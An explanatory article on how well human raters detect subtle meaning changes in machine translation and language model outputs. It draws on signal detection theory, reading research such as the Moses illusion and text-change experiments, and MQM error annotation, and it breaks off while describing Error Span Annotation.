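# How reliably human raters detect subtle meaning changes in model outputs

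## What counts as a subtle meaning change, and how detection is measured

A human rater reads text that a machine has produced and judges how good it is. To evaluate translation systems and language models, developers ask raters to score a sample of outputs from each system, then rank the systems by average score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) explains that people still do this work because a sentence has many correct translations and nobody can list them all in advance, which limits what an automatic score can measure. Developers also use raters' judgements to train models. They show raters two outputs for the same request and record which one they prefer. Many thousands of these records, called preference labels, can train a reward model, which then scores outputs in the raters' place to guide the training of another model.

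Both uses assume that a rater will notice when an output's content is wrong. This is fairly safe to assume for gibberish, but much less so for an output that reads well and differs from the truth by a word.

Suppose a medical article contains the sentence "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in adults over 65", and a model asked for a summary writes "The drug reduces the risk of stroke." The article is the source, the text the output should be faithful to. The output drops the hedge "may" and the age limit, so a possible benefit for older people becomes an established benefit for everybody.

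### Meaning and style

A different rewriting of the same sentence is "In people older than 65, this medicine may lower the chance of a stroke." Most of the content words are new, but a doctor would learn the same thing from it, so this is a change of style. A meaning change is a difference in wording that alters what the text asserts, and the number of altered words is a poor guide to whether one has occurred.

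A rough test is to look for a situation in which the source is true and the output false. If the drug showed some promise in 70-year-olds and did nothing for 40-year-olds, the source sentence would be true and the summary false. No such situation exists for the "medicine" version. The test works less well for omissions. If a summary leaves out a sentence about side effects, everything that remains may still be true. Whether the omission is an error depends on the summary's purpose, since every summary leaves something out.

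Translation researchers make the same distinction. *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (Briakou and Carpuat, 2020) separates differences in meaning from differences in how two languages encode the same information. Freitag and colleagues use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark each error and assign it a category, with separate categories for accuracy, fluency and style. For text that a model has edited, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes of voice and tone from changes to what the writer meant.

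The form of an edit does not always determine whether it changes the meaning. A missing comma is normally a minor flaw, but Freitag and colleagues give the exception of "Let's eat, grandma", where removing the comma makes grandma the thing being eaten instead of the person addressed. A changed number is not always an error, either. *Critical error categories and examples*, Specia's guidelines for professional translators, accepts "32 Fahrenheit" as a rendering of "0 Celsius" because the temperature is the same.

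Researchers must separately choose how strictly to define equivalence. *Measuring Fine-Grained Semantic Equivalence with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022) contrasts two standards. Two sentences meet the looser standard if they convey the same overall information, even with minor differences, but the strict standard allows no difference in meaning. A lenient reader could pass the drug summary on the looser standard, since both sentences are about a drug that lowers the risk of stroke. Briakou and Carpuat offer a less clear-cut pair from Wikipedia, in which the English text says a song has served as an unofficial Canadian national anthem and the French text calls it an English Canadian patriotic song. These claims overlap but are not the same, and reasonable people will disagree about whether the difference matters.

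### The main kinds

The table gives one example of each kind of meaning change. The examples of substitution, omission, addition, negation and number come from Specia, who shows the faulty translations as back-translations into English.

| Kind | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted word | Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus | Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus |
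| Omission | Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus | You will catch the coronavirus |
| Addition | They are the worst band! | Cold Play are the worst band! |
| Negation | Don't buy this product! | Do buy this product! |
| Number | The meeting is at 8am | The meeting is at 8pm |
| Quantifier or scope | Most patients in the trial improved | Patients improve |
| Lost hedge | The additive may cause headaches | The additive causes headaches |
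| Wrong attribution | According to the manufacturer, the drug is safe | According to the regulator, the drug is safe |

These kinds of change overlap, and inventories divide them differently. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), for example, has separate categories for negation and antonyms (words swapped for their opposites), although either can reverse a sentence's meaning. The missing age limit in the drug summary can be classed as an omission, based on the words, or a change of scope, based on the claim.

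The scope of a claim can change without any conspicuous word going missing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe three ways a summary can broaden a scientific finding. It can drop the quantifier and leave a generic statement, such as "children like sweets", which might refer to some children, most of them or all of them. It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result about the people in one study becomes a claim about people now. It can also turn a description into a recommendation, so that a therapy that benefited patients becomes one that doctors should prescribe. The "patients improve" example in the table combines the lost quantifier with the change of tense.

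Researchers classify changes to hedges differently. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats "may cause" and "causes" as having the same semantic meaning, and studies certainty as a separate property. Specia's guidelines put replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" in the same category as removing a negation. Specia's grouping seems better for anyone who has to act on the sentence, since telling a doctor that a drug works is different from saying that it might. Belem and colleagues also count phrases such as "according to" as markers of certainty. Deleting the attribution in the last row of the table would therefore be a different kind of error, because it would turn somebody's claim about safety into a plain statement that the drug is safe.

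### What makes a change subtle

A meaning change is subtle if it leaves the text fluent and plausible, so that only a check against the source or the facts exposes it. Two of Specia's examples get a name wrong, but only the second is subtle. In the first, a translation turns Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, into "Beautiful Pichai", which a reader without the source will probably notice. In the second, "LG releases new smartphone" becomes "Samsung releases new smartphone", which gives that reader no reason to suspect an error.

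Researchers often test raters by planting errors, so that the true answer is known, but plausible errors are hard to produce on purpose. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, discusses this difficulty. In one test sentence, deleting a negation produced the statement that the operator may exceed "the maximum permitted speed of 540 rpm". The sentence contradicts itself, so a reader can catch the error without knowing anything about the machine. Permission to exceed "the speed of 540 rpm" would have been believable and dangerous. In Czech and Slovenian, the same deletion can leave the sentence negative, because these languages mark negation twice and a word for "nobody" or "no" remains after "ne" is removed. A test built from such items would not measure how well raters detect subtle changes.

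The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its consequences. Belem and colleagues describe a radiology report that gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase drops the hedge and attributes the finding to the disease, which could lead a clinician to treat it too early. Peters and Chin-Yee describe a diabetes study which concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, improved blood-sugar control more than placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. The model's version called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It dropped the doses, the comparison with placebo and the time limit, and added the word "safe", which has no counterpart in the original conclusion. The sentence is still about the right drug, disease and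 age group, and nothing in it looks odd.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure detection, an experimenter gives a rater a set of segments, usually sentences or short paragraphs, only some of which contain a meaning change. Reporting an error in an altered segment is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting an error in a faithful segment is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of altered segments that the rater reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful segments reported.

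*On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading* (Pegado and Grainger, 2020) applies these definitions to changed words. Participants see two short sequences of words, one after the other, and answer "same" or "different". Answering "different" is a hit if the sequences differ and a false alarm if they are identical.

A hit rate on its own can mislead badly. A rater who reports an error in every segment has a hit rate of 100 per cent and has detected nothing. Signal detection theory deals with this by treating each judgement as a matter of evidence and threshold. Every segment leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Altered segments leave more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, because some faithful sentences look odd and some altered ones look fine. The rater reports an error whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the criterion. Sensitivity,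 written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, about 84 per cent gives 1, and about 16 per cent gives −1. The simple form of the calculation assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide.

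Take an invented test with 100 altered segments and 100 faithful ones, the altered ones all resembling the drug summary. Rater A reports an error in 70 of the altered segments and in 10 of the faithful ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, A's sensitivity is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. A rater who guessed would have equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of zero. Two more raters take the same test:

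| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 40% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

B and C both miss 60 of 100 errors, so they would look equally bad if only misses were counted. But B separates altered from faithful segments as well as A does, and only demands more evidence before reporting an error. C can barely tell altered segments from faithful ones. The last column, c, measures a rater's leaning towards reporting or silence. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, calculate it as minus one half of the sum of the two z-values, so zero means no leaning either way and a positive value means a leaning towards silence.

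The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Telling B to report suspected changes as well as certain ones would probably turn many misses into hits, but it would also produce some more false alarms. The same instruction would mostly lead C to report more changes, whether real or not.

Nartker and colleagues study people who fail to report unexpected objects on a screen. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether anything was unusual may have seen something but felt unsure of it, doubted that it counted as unusual, or feared having to identify it. A rater who vaguely feels that the drug summary is too strong has similar reasons to move on if reporting the problem means marking the exact words and naming the type of error. To separate caution from blindness, Nartker and colleagues include trials with nothing to notice, which supply the false-alarm rate, and a test of raters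 needs faithful segments for the same reason.

If a rater raises no false alarms, z in the formula is infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. A harder problem is that the false-alarm rate requires a count of the opportunities for a false alarm. A same-or-different task provides that count, but a task where raters mark errors anywhere in running text does not, because the places where an error might have been cannot be counted. For that kind of task, d′ can be calculated only if the experimenter scores whole segments as reported or not reported.

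### Noticing, agreeing and being right

Noticing a change, agreeing with other raters and being right are three different things, and a study that measures one can easily be mistaken for a study of another. If three raters give the drug summary full marks without opening the article, they agree perfectly, but none of them has noticed any errors. Suppose two raters do compare it with the article, and one flags "reduces" as too strong while the other flags the missing age limit. Each has caught a real error and missed another, and on a strict comparison of their flags they disagree completely.

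Noticing a change does not guarantee a correct judgement either. A rater might see that "may" has been removed and assume the edit only tightened the prose. A rater can also reach the right verdict on the sentence without detecting what is wrong with it, for example by giving the summary a low score in the mistaken belief that the article was about heart attacks.

The statistical literature calls this the difference between reliability and validity. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat consistency among raters as a precondition for valid data, because if raters contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. But they warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Agreement coefficients do not remove this problem, because they correct only for agreement by chance. James (2026),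 in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. When the meaning change is subtle, raters in a hurry will tend to skip the comparison with the source, and everyone who skips it will agree that the drug summary looks fine.

Low agreement can also mislead. James notes that it may reflect real ambiguity in the material, and some meaning changes are slight enough to be ambiguous. Specia's guidelines class "Stop editing my site!" as a minor deviation from "Stop editing my page!", below the threshold for a critical error. One careful rater might mark this change and another might not, even if both noticed it.

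## Why readers overlook changed words

People can read every word of a sentence and still not notice that one of them is wrong. In reading experiments, they answer questions that have no correct answer, and when they reread a story moments later, they fail to notice that a word has changed. A common explanation is that readers work out a text's meaning only in as much detail as their purpose requires.

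### Good-enough reading

Ferreira and colleagues argued in 2002 that readers usually analyse a sentence only partially, in a way that is "good enough" for the task at hand. Earlier theories of comprehension had assumed that readers analyse each sentence fully and settle on one interpretation. In one of Ferreira and colleagues' examples, people often take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. The grammar is unambiguous, but readers can reach a plausible meaning with less effort by relying on the words "dog", "bitten" and "man" and on general knowledge.

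Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, divides the proposal into three claims: readers leave ambiguities unresolved, they rely on rules of thumb such as taking the first noun as the one who acts, and they analyse a sentence deeply only if the task requires it. The third claim matters most for rating, because it implies that the questions raters have to answer affect what they notice. One experiment in Frances's review tested it with sentences like "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", where either woman could have done the scratching. Readers who expected only superficial questions read these sentences faster than unambiguous versions, apparently because they didn't decide who had scratched herself. When readers expected questions about the scratching, they read the ambiguous sentences no faster.

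By the same logic, someone who only has to judge whether the drug summary is clear may take in little more than that the drug helps against strokes. "May reduce" and "reduces" both fit that impression, so losing the hedge would not change it.

The theory as a whole has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Frances found 531 works that cite the 2002 paper, but only 21 of them directly tested its claims on healthy adults, and the results were mixed. Frances also considers the theory too vague to be falsifiable, since almost any result can be made to fit it. Some of the errors may instead be failures of memory. In experiments with German sentences, people correctly judged whether a sentence was plausible but then made mistakes about who had done what to whom. They could hardly have judged plausibility without working out the roles, so the researchers concluded that they had understood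 the sentence and then forgotten part of it. Either explanation could account for a missed word change.

### The Moses illusion

The best-known example of seemingly careless reading is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first studied this in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that participants gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3 per cent of such questions, even though they knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

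In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the sentence was true. The error rate fell to 26.5 per cent. Either of two changes could explain the drop, because the name was more prominent and the question had become a statement, which people were being invited to check. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, lists a cleaner test by Brédart and Modolo. Working in French, they used true-or-false statements throughout and varied which phrase the sentence emphasised. People missed the wrong name far less often when it stood in the emphasised phrase ("It was Moses who...") than when the emphasis fell on another word (9.2 against 34.1 per cent).

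Readers are also more likely to miss a wrong word when it resembles the right one. They notice the error in "Nixon took two animals of each kind on the Ark". In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people missed 29 per cent of closely related substitutes and 16 per cent of more distant ones. Subtle meaning changes in model outputs are usually close substitutes, which makes them harder for raters to detect. For example, "Samsung releases new smartphone" swaps one phone maker for another, much as the question about the ark swaps one Old Testament figure for another.

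Readers can also overlook an error when the wrong word fits the rest of the situation. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. According to Büttner's summary, 26 to 46 per cent noticed that survivors should not be buried when the question was about a plane crash, depending on its wording, compared with 73 to 93 per cent when it was about a bicycle crash. People associate burials with plane crashes, so they had less reason to look at the individual words. In another version, 60 per cent noticed the error when the question used "survivors", but only 17.5 per cent did when it used a word such as "injured", which merely presupposes that the person is alive.

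### Politeness, effort and payment

People may notice the wrong name in the Moses question but answer the question they assume the experimenter meant to ask, or they may not care enough to check. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested both possibilities in four experiments with 914 participants in total. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted like the Moses question. The options always included "don't know" and a separate "can't say", which the instructions gave as the right answer to an unanswerable question.

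The illusion persisted even when the right answer was always on the screen. In the first experiment, 98 students gave the wrong "Moses" answer to 49 per cent of the distorted questions. Ignorance does not explain this either. In the second experiment, the researchers later asked participants for the underlying facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Excluding questions whose facts a participant did not know lowered the error rate only from 54 to 52 per cent.

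Because half the questions were sound, hits and false alarms can both be counted. The students in the first experiment chose "can't say" for 39 per cent of the distorted questions and 11 per cent of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.8. They had some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, and a clear leaning towards answering anyway. (These values come from group averages, so they are approximate.)

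The third and fourth experiments added financial incentives. In the best-paid condition, students won 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. In the third experiment, these students gave an average of 8.05 Moses answers out of 20, compared with 9.58 among students whose answers earned no money. The fourth experiment found a smaller difference, 7.49 compared with 8.24, which could have been due to chance.

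When Speckmann and Unkelbach pooled the two experiments, payment reduced Moses answers by a small but statistically reliable amount. They calculated that they had paid about €4 for each wrong answer avoided. The gain in noticing was even smaller. With the highest payment, Moses answers fell by 1.1 per person, but correct "can't say" answers rose by only 0.4, and much of the remainder went to "don't know". Since d′ calculated from the pooled averages was about 1.1 with or without payment, the money mostly made people more careful about committing to an answer.

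Instructions may reduce these errors more than payment does. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (cited in Büttner), participants judged whether questions were accurately phrased. They missed 18.3 per cent of the distortions when the instructions stressed accuracy, and 32.9 per cent when the instructions balanced accuracy against speed. Other research found that the illusion is weaker when text is harder to read and among subject experts. Language model output is usually very easy to read, so raters may be more likely to miss changes in it.

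### Changing a word between two readings

In studies of the Moses illusion, readers check a sentence against general knowledge. Text-change detection, a method that Sanford and colleagues developed, is closer to checking an output against its source because readers compare two texts.

In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004) tested whether readers notice a changed word. Participants read a short text at normal speed. The text disappeared, and after a blank screen it returned, sometimes with one word changed. Participants then said whether anything had changed and, if so, which word.

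The researchers varied how close the new word was in meaning to the old one, changing "cider" to either "beer" or "music". They also varied the focus, which is the part of the sentence that the grammar or the context singles out. "What Jamie really liked was the cider, apparently" focuses on the cider, whereas "It was Jamie who really liked the cider, apparently" focuses on Jamie. In a second experiment, the wording of the critical sentence stayed the same and an earlier sentence set the focus. A text about the arrest of "the man with the hat" began either with everybody wondering which man got into trouble, which makes the hat important, or with everybody wondering what was going on that night.

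Focus helped readers notice the change from "cider" to "beer" but made no difference to the change from "cider" to "music". Sturt and colleagues explained this by how much detail readers store about a word. A reader whose attention is on Jamie may store "cider" only as some kind of drink, which "beer" still matches when the text reappears but "music" does not. When the cider is in focus, the reader stores something more specific, and "beer" no longer matches.

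This explanation is attractive and closely matches the good-enough account. But Bohan and Filik point out in *Perspective effects during reading* that readers in the earlier experiments noticed nearly all the distant changes with or without focus, so focus could hardly improve detection. Focus may help with every kind of change, and the test may have been too easy to show it.

Their own experiment had more room. Thirty-two students read 24 four-sentence stories about two characters, mixed with 48 filler texts, and half of all the texts contained a change. The students read each story from one character's perspective. In a story about a weekend cookery school, John is good at making "cakes", which changed to "buns" or "sweets", and Jane is good at making "soup", which changed to "broth" or "pasta". The typeface also changed between the two readings, so that nobody could spot the new word by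 its look alone. The students noticed these shares of the changes:

| Changed word | Close in meaning | Distant in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the reader's character | 49% | 80% |
| Relevant to the other character | 34% | 60% |

Relevance raised detection of both kinds of change, by 15 and 20 percentage points. Even in the best case for close changes, readers missed about half of them. Yet they answered 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, so a comprehension test would not have identified the people who missed changes.

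The rates for close changes include both harmless misses and harmful ones, such as mistaking beer for cider. By the definition used here, a change from "soup" to "broth" barely alters the meaning, and one of the changes in Bohan and Filik's second experiment was from "spacious" to "roomy". A reader who remembers the meaning of a story but forgets its exact wording will miss such changes, but these misses don't matter when rating content.

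The second experiment used one long story about a house, which participants read from the perspective of either a burglar or a house-buyer. Those with low scores on a test of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) concentrated on what mattered to their role. When reading as burglars, they noticed 88 per cent of the changes relevant to a burglar and 52 per cent of those relevant to a buyer. Participants with high scores noticed about three quarters of both. The low group had only 11 people and the high group 13, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

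### Complicated sentences

Difficult sentences also make changes harder to notice. *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load* (Sanford, Sanford and colleagues, 2005) compared easier sentence structures, roughly like "the editor who praised the author", with harder ones, like "the editor whom the author praised". It also varied how much readers had to keep track of to work out whom a sentence was about. Readers noticed fewer changes in the harder versions, although a separate experiment confirmed that readers still understood the sentences.

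Difficulty affected close and distant changes alike, unlike focus in the cider experiments. Sanford and colleagues suggested that difficulty makes the memory of a word harder to reach, rather than making the stored meaning vaguer. If so, it is less dangerous for raters who have the source on screen, because they can look up a forgotten word, whereas a rater with a vague impression has no reason to look.

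*Change detection* found much less of a problem among people reading in a single language. It used pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". These readers noticed nearly all the changes in every condition, regardless of the focus or how close the new word was in meaning. The changed word was always the subject of its sentence, and the texts were short, which may explain the difference from Bohan and Filik's stories. Readers don't always overlook close changes, and the difficulty can apparently disappear when the text is short enough.

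The same study tested bilinguals, who read the first sentence in English and the second in French. They noticed changes more often when the word was in focus, and more often when the new word was unrelated to the old one. Both effects would be expected from good-enough reading, and the bilingual condition is the one most like checking a translation.

### Errors in full view

Memory is not the whole problem, because readers also miss errors that are visible on the page. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review experiments in which participants read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet" and then said whether anything was wrong. They noticed a repeated "the" only 46 per cent of the time and a missing "the" 67 per cent of the time, but a repeated noun about 90 per cent of the time.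 Eye tracking showed that they had often looked directly at both copies of "the", but even then they reported the error in only 66 per cent of cases.

Reading speed explains only a small part of this. Slower readers noticed somewhat more errors of certain kinds, but individual readers did not read unusually fast when they missed an error. Their eye movements during these misses looked the same as for a correct sentence, which suggests that many misses are real failures to notice, not just reluctance to report a suspicion. However, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a thesis on errors of meaning, found weak signs that readers had registered some anomalies they never reported.

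Huang and Staub favour an explanation in which readers unconsciously correct what they see. Writers make slips and eyes misread, so a sensible reader looks for the message that most probably lay behind the words. In symbols:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

Readers tend to infer the intended message from how likely it was to begin with and how easily it could have turned into the words they see. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" is an unlikely message, and leaving out "to" is an easy slip, so readers tend to understand that the daughter received the candle. They are less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers seldom insert an extra word by accident.

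This kind of inference could mislead raters. A rater who has just read in the source that a drug may reduce the risk of stroke has good reason to expect the same message in the summary, and might read it into a sentence that makes a stronger claim. No experiment in the review tested this, and a sentence that has lost its "may" is still well formed, so there is nothing in it to correct. But the risk follows directly from the theory, and it would be greatest for raters who trust the system they are checking.

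Readers overlook visible errors of meaning as well as errors of form, such as missing or doubled function words. In *Shallow semantic processing of text* (Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman, 2007), readers frequently failed to report the problem in a sentence saying that Amanda was bouncing all over because she had taken too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Less skilled readers had particular difficulty with self-contradictory phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants".

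### Rare errors

Bohan and Filik put a change in half of their texts in one experiment and in 60 per cent of the paragraphs in the other. A rater checking a good translation system will see serious errors far less often, and this may make them harder to catch. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare.

It is less clear whether rarity also makes readers miss subtle changes in text. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Gibson and colleagues, described by Huang and Staub, in which participants were more likely to "correct" an implausible sentence into a sensible one when few of the other sentences were implausible. This suggests that rarity affects how people interpret text, but the researchers asked comprehension questions, such as whether the daughter in a sentence had received something, and did not ask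 whether participants had noticed an error. The implausible sentences were also obviously odd, unlike subtle meaning changes. It is a reasonable guess that raters miss more changes when changes are rare, and that laboratory detection rates therefore overstate how many they catch in practice, but the evidence still comes mainly from studies using pictures.

Readers also seem to overlook errors that are common in everyday writing. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked 211 Danish high-school students to skim two texts and underline every language error. The texts contained 100 errors in about 1,500 words, and the students found 54 per cent of them. They underlined under 1 per cent of the correct words, so they guessed little. They found 71 per cent of the word-order errors, which native writers rarely make, but only 33 per cent of the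 spelling mistakes, which are common in student essays. But common errors also tend to sound like the correct form, so the study does not show how much of the difference is due to familiarity.

### From reading experiments to rating

In a text-change experiment, readers can no longer see the first version when the second appears. But raters often see the source and the output together, or two outputs side by side, and can compare them as often as they like. This should prevent misses caused by forgetting, and for a single short sentence it may prevent most misses. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

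Showing raters both texts may not solve the problem, partly because they still rely on memory, though for a shorter time. They read one text at a time and compare it with what they remember from their last look at the other. For a translated sentence, they may need to remember only a few words, but for a summary of a long article, the demand on memory is closer to that in Bohan and Filik's stories, or greater.

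Readers do not always use the right information even when they have it. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts just before they answered distorted questions. In Büttner's table, these participants gave the Moses-type answer 31 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not studied the facts. Cook (2000), in *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, used passages that included the right word and later referred back to it with a wrong one. Reading times suggested that people missed the mismatch more often when the two words were closely related.

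The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to rating, because the texts, the readers and the share of altered items differ. The conditions that produce misses are a better guide. Raters are most likely to miss a changed word when it is close in meaning to the original, is away from the main point of the sentence, fits the situation, and is part of a complicated structure. In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues studied italics and other devices that draw a reader's attention to part of a text. A rating procedure could in principle counteract some misses by marking the numbers, names and hedges that a rater ought to compare with the source. It would have to mark them before the rater forms an opinion of the output, because a plausible error gives the rater no reason to go back to the source.

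## How translation evaluators mark and score errors

For decades, raters of machine translation who noticed a changed word could record it only through an overall judgement of the translation. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers compare translation systems, raters at first graded each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the source's content survived. From 2008 they ranked competing translations, and in 2017 they switched to scoring each one from 0 to 100.

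A score of 78 could mean that the rater disliked the phrasing, or saw a wrong number and thought it unimportant. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *MQM*, complained that evaluations were often "subjective statements of taste". For instance, if a client orders a Korean translation of an English text without saying how formal it should be, reasonable reviewers can disagree about the result.

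Vague scores did less harm when most translations were bad. As systems improved, the differences between them became small enough that noise in the ratings could hide them. Freitag and colleagues argued that any score depends on errors the rater has identified, at least implicitly, so raters should write those errors down. Researchers can then compute a score from the list, weighting errors to suit their purpose. The list also makes missed errors easier to study, because a second person can check each mark against the source and look for errors the first rater missed.

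### Marking an error with MQM

MQM is a set of error categories and guidelines from which each evaluation project builds its own version. It grew out of two EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. A volunteer council has developed it since 2016, according to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024). Members of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* aim to update it for text from large language models.

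Freitag and colleagues built a version for general machine translation. Their raters, who were professional translators, worked as follows:

1. Read each segment next to its source, with both documents in view, in the order of the text. Raters could go back and change earlier marks.
2. Highlight the words that are wrong, as narrowly as possible. Two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors, but if several errors fall on the same words, only the most severe counts.
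3. Choose a category for the error.
4. Choose a severity.

An error is major if it may mislead the reader through a significant change in meaning, or if it appears in a prominent part of the text. A minor error would not mislead anyone but makes the text less clear, fluent or appealing. Raters can also log a personal preference as neutral, which carries no penalty. Many versions of MQM have a fourth level, critical, but Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on what the text is for.

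Raters mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. Anyone studying missed errors has to allow for this limit, since a rater may have noticed an error in a very bad segment but already marked five others. If a segment is too garbled for the rater to identify separate errors, the rater marks all of it as a non-translation.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
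| Accuracy | Mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for the context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Locale convention | Format of addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers, times |
| Other | Any other issue |
| Source error | A mistake in the original |
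| Non-translation | The whole segment |

Most subtle meaning changes belong in the accuracy branch. Suppose the original sentence about the stroke drug is translated into German. Writing "heart attack" instead of "stroke" is a mistranslation, because it misrepresents the source. Leaving out the age limit is an omission. Calling the drug "safe" without support in the source is an addition. Untranslated text, such as the English word "stroke" left in the German sentence, is usually the least subtle of the four errors, since a reader can spot it without seeing the source.

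Mistranslation made up 33 per cent of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' raters marked in English–German translations and 42 per cent in Chinese–English. Omissions made up 4 and 9 per cent respectively, and additions 2 and 1 per cent. These figures cover only the errors that raters marked, so if omissions are harder to notice than wrong words, their true share is higher.

MQM's mistranslation category is also broad. It can include reversed negations, wrong numbers, widened claims and lost hedges, none of which has its own label. MQM data therefore cannot show whether raters catch wrong numbers more reliably than lost hedges unless someone sorts the marked errors by hand.

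Longer lists of error types can include categories that overlap or are oddly placed. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) count 36 subcategories in MQM's core version and about 200 in the full one. "Date format" overlaps with "Date/time", for example, and "Unjustified euphemism" is listed under mistranslation. Popov and colleagues cut the list to ten categories plus "other" and separate errors of meaning from errors of form.

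### Turning marks into a score

Freitag and colleagues give each error a number of penalty points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalty points, averaged over the raters, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25. A system's score is the average over its segments. Except for minor punctuation errors and non-translations, an error's category doesn't affect the score. A rater who can't decide whether a lost "may" is an omission or a mistranslation can pick either without changing the score, but a major error carries five times the penalty of a minor one.

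Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10, with minor errors fixed at 1. The MQM standard recommends 10 for major errors. For each weight, they used resampling to test how stable the ranking of systems was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. It suits ranking translation systems, but it does not mean that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one.

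Punctuation accounted for a fifth of all marked errors in the English–German data, but because it carries a low weight, it contributed less than 2 per cent of the machine translations' penalty points. Accuracy errors contributed 62 per cent of those points.

Suppose the German translation turns "may reduce" into "reduces", has one awkward phrase and has a minor punctuation error. A rater who finds all three, and grades the first as a major mistranslation, gives 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. A rater who misses the mistranslation gives 1.1, a very good score, even though the sentence overstates what a drug does. If one of three raters misses it, the segment's score is (6.1 + 6.1 + 1.1) ÷ 3, or 4.4. If two miss it, the score is 2.8.

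Averaging raters' scores counts a missing mark as evidence against the error. This is reasonable when the raters who marked it might be wrong, but it handles subtle errors poorly, because checking the highlighted word against the source again would usually show whether the error is real. The original marks are still in the data, so researchers who want to find errors, and not just rank systems, can collect every rater's marks and check them.

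Missed errors have little effect on how systems rank if evaluators miss a similar share of every system's errors, because all the scores then look better than they should by a similar proportion. They distort the ranking when one system's errors are harder to see than another's. A system that writes smoothly but occasionally changes the meaning would benefit most.

### Error Span Annotation

Since categories hardly affect the score, evaluators who only want to rank systems could do without them. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure, ESA, that leaves them out. Raters highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The scale has four labelled points: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100.

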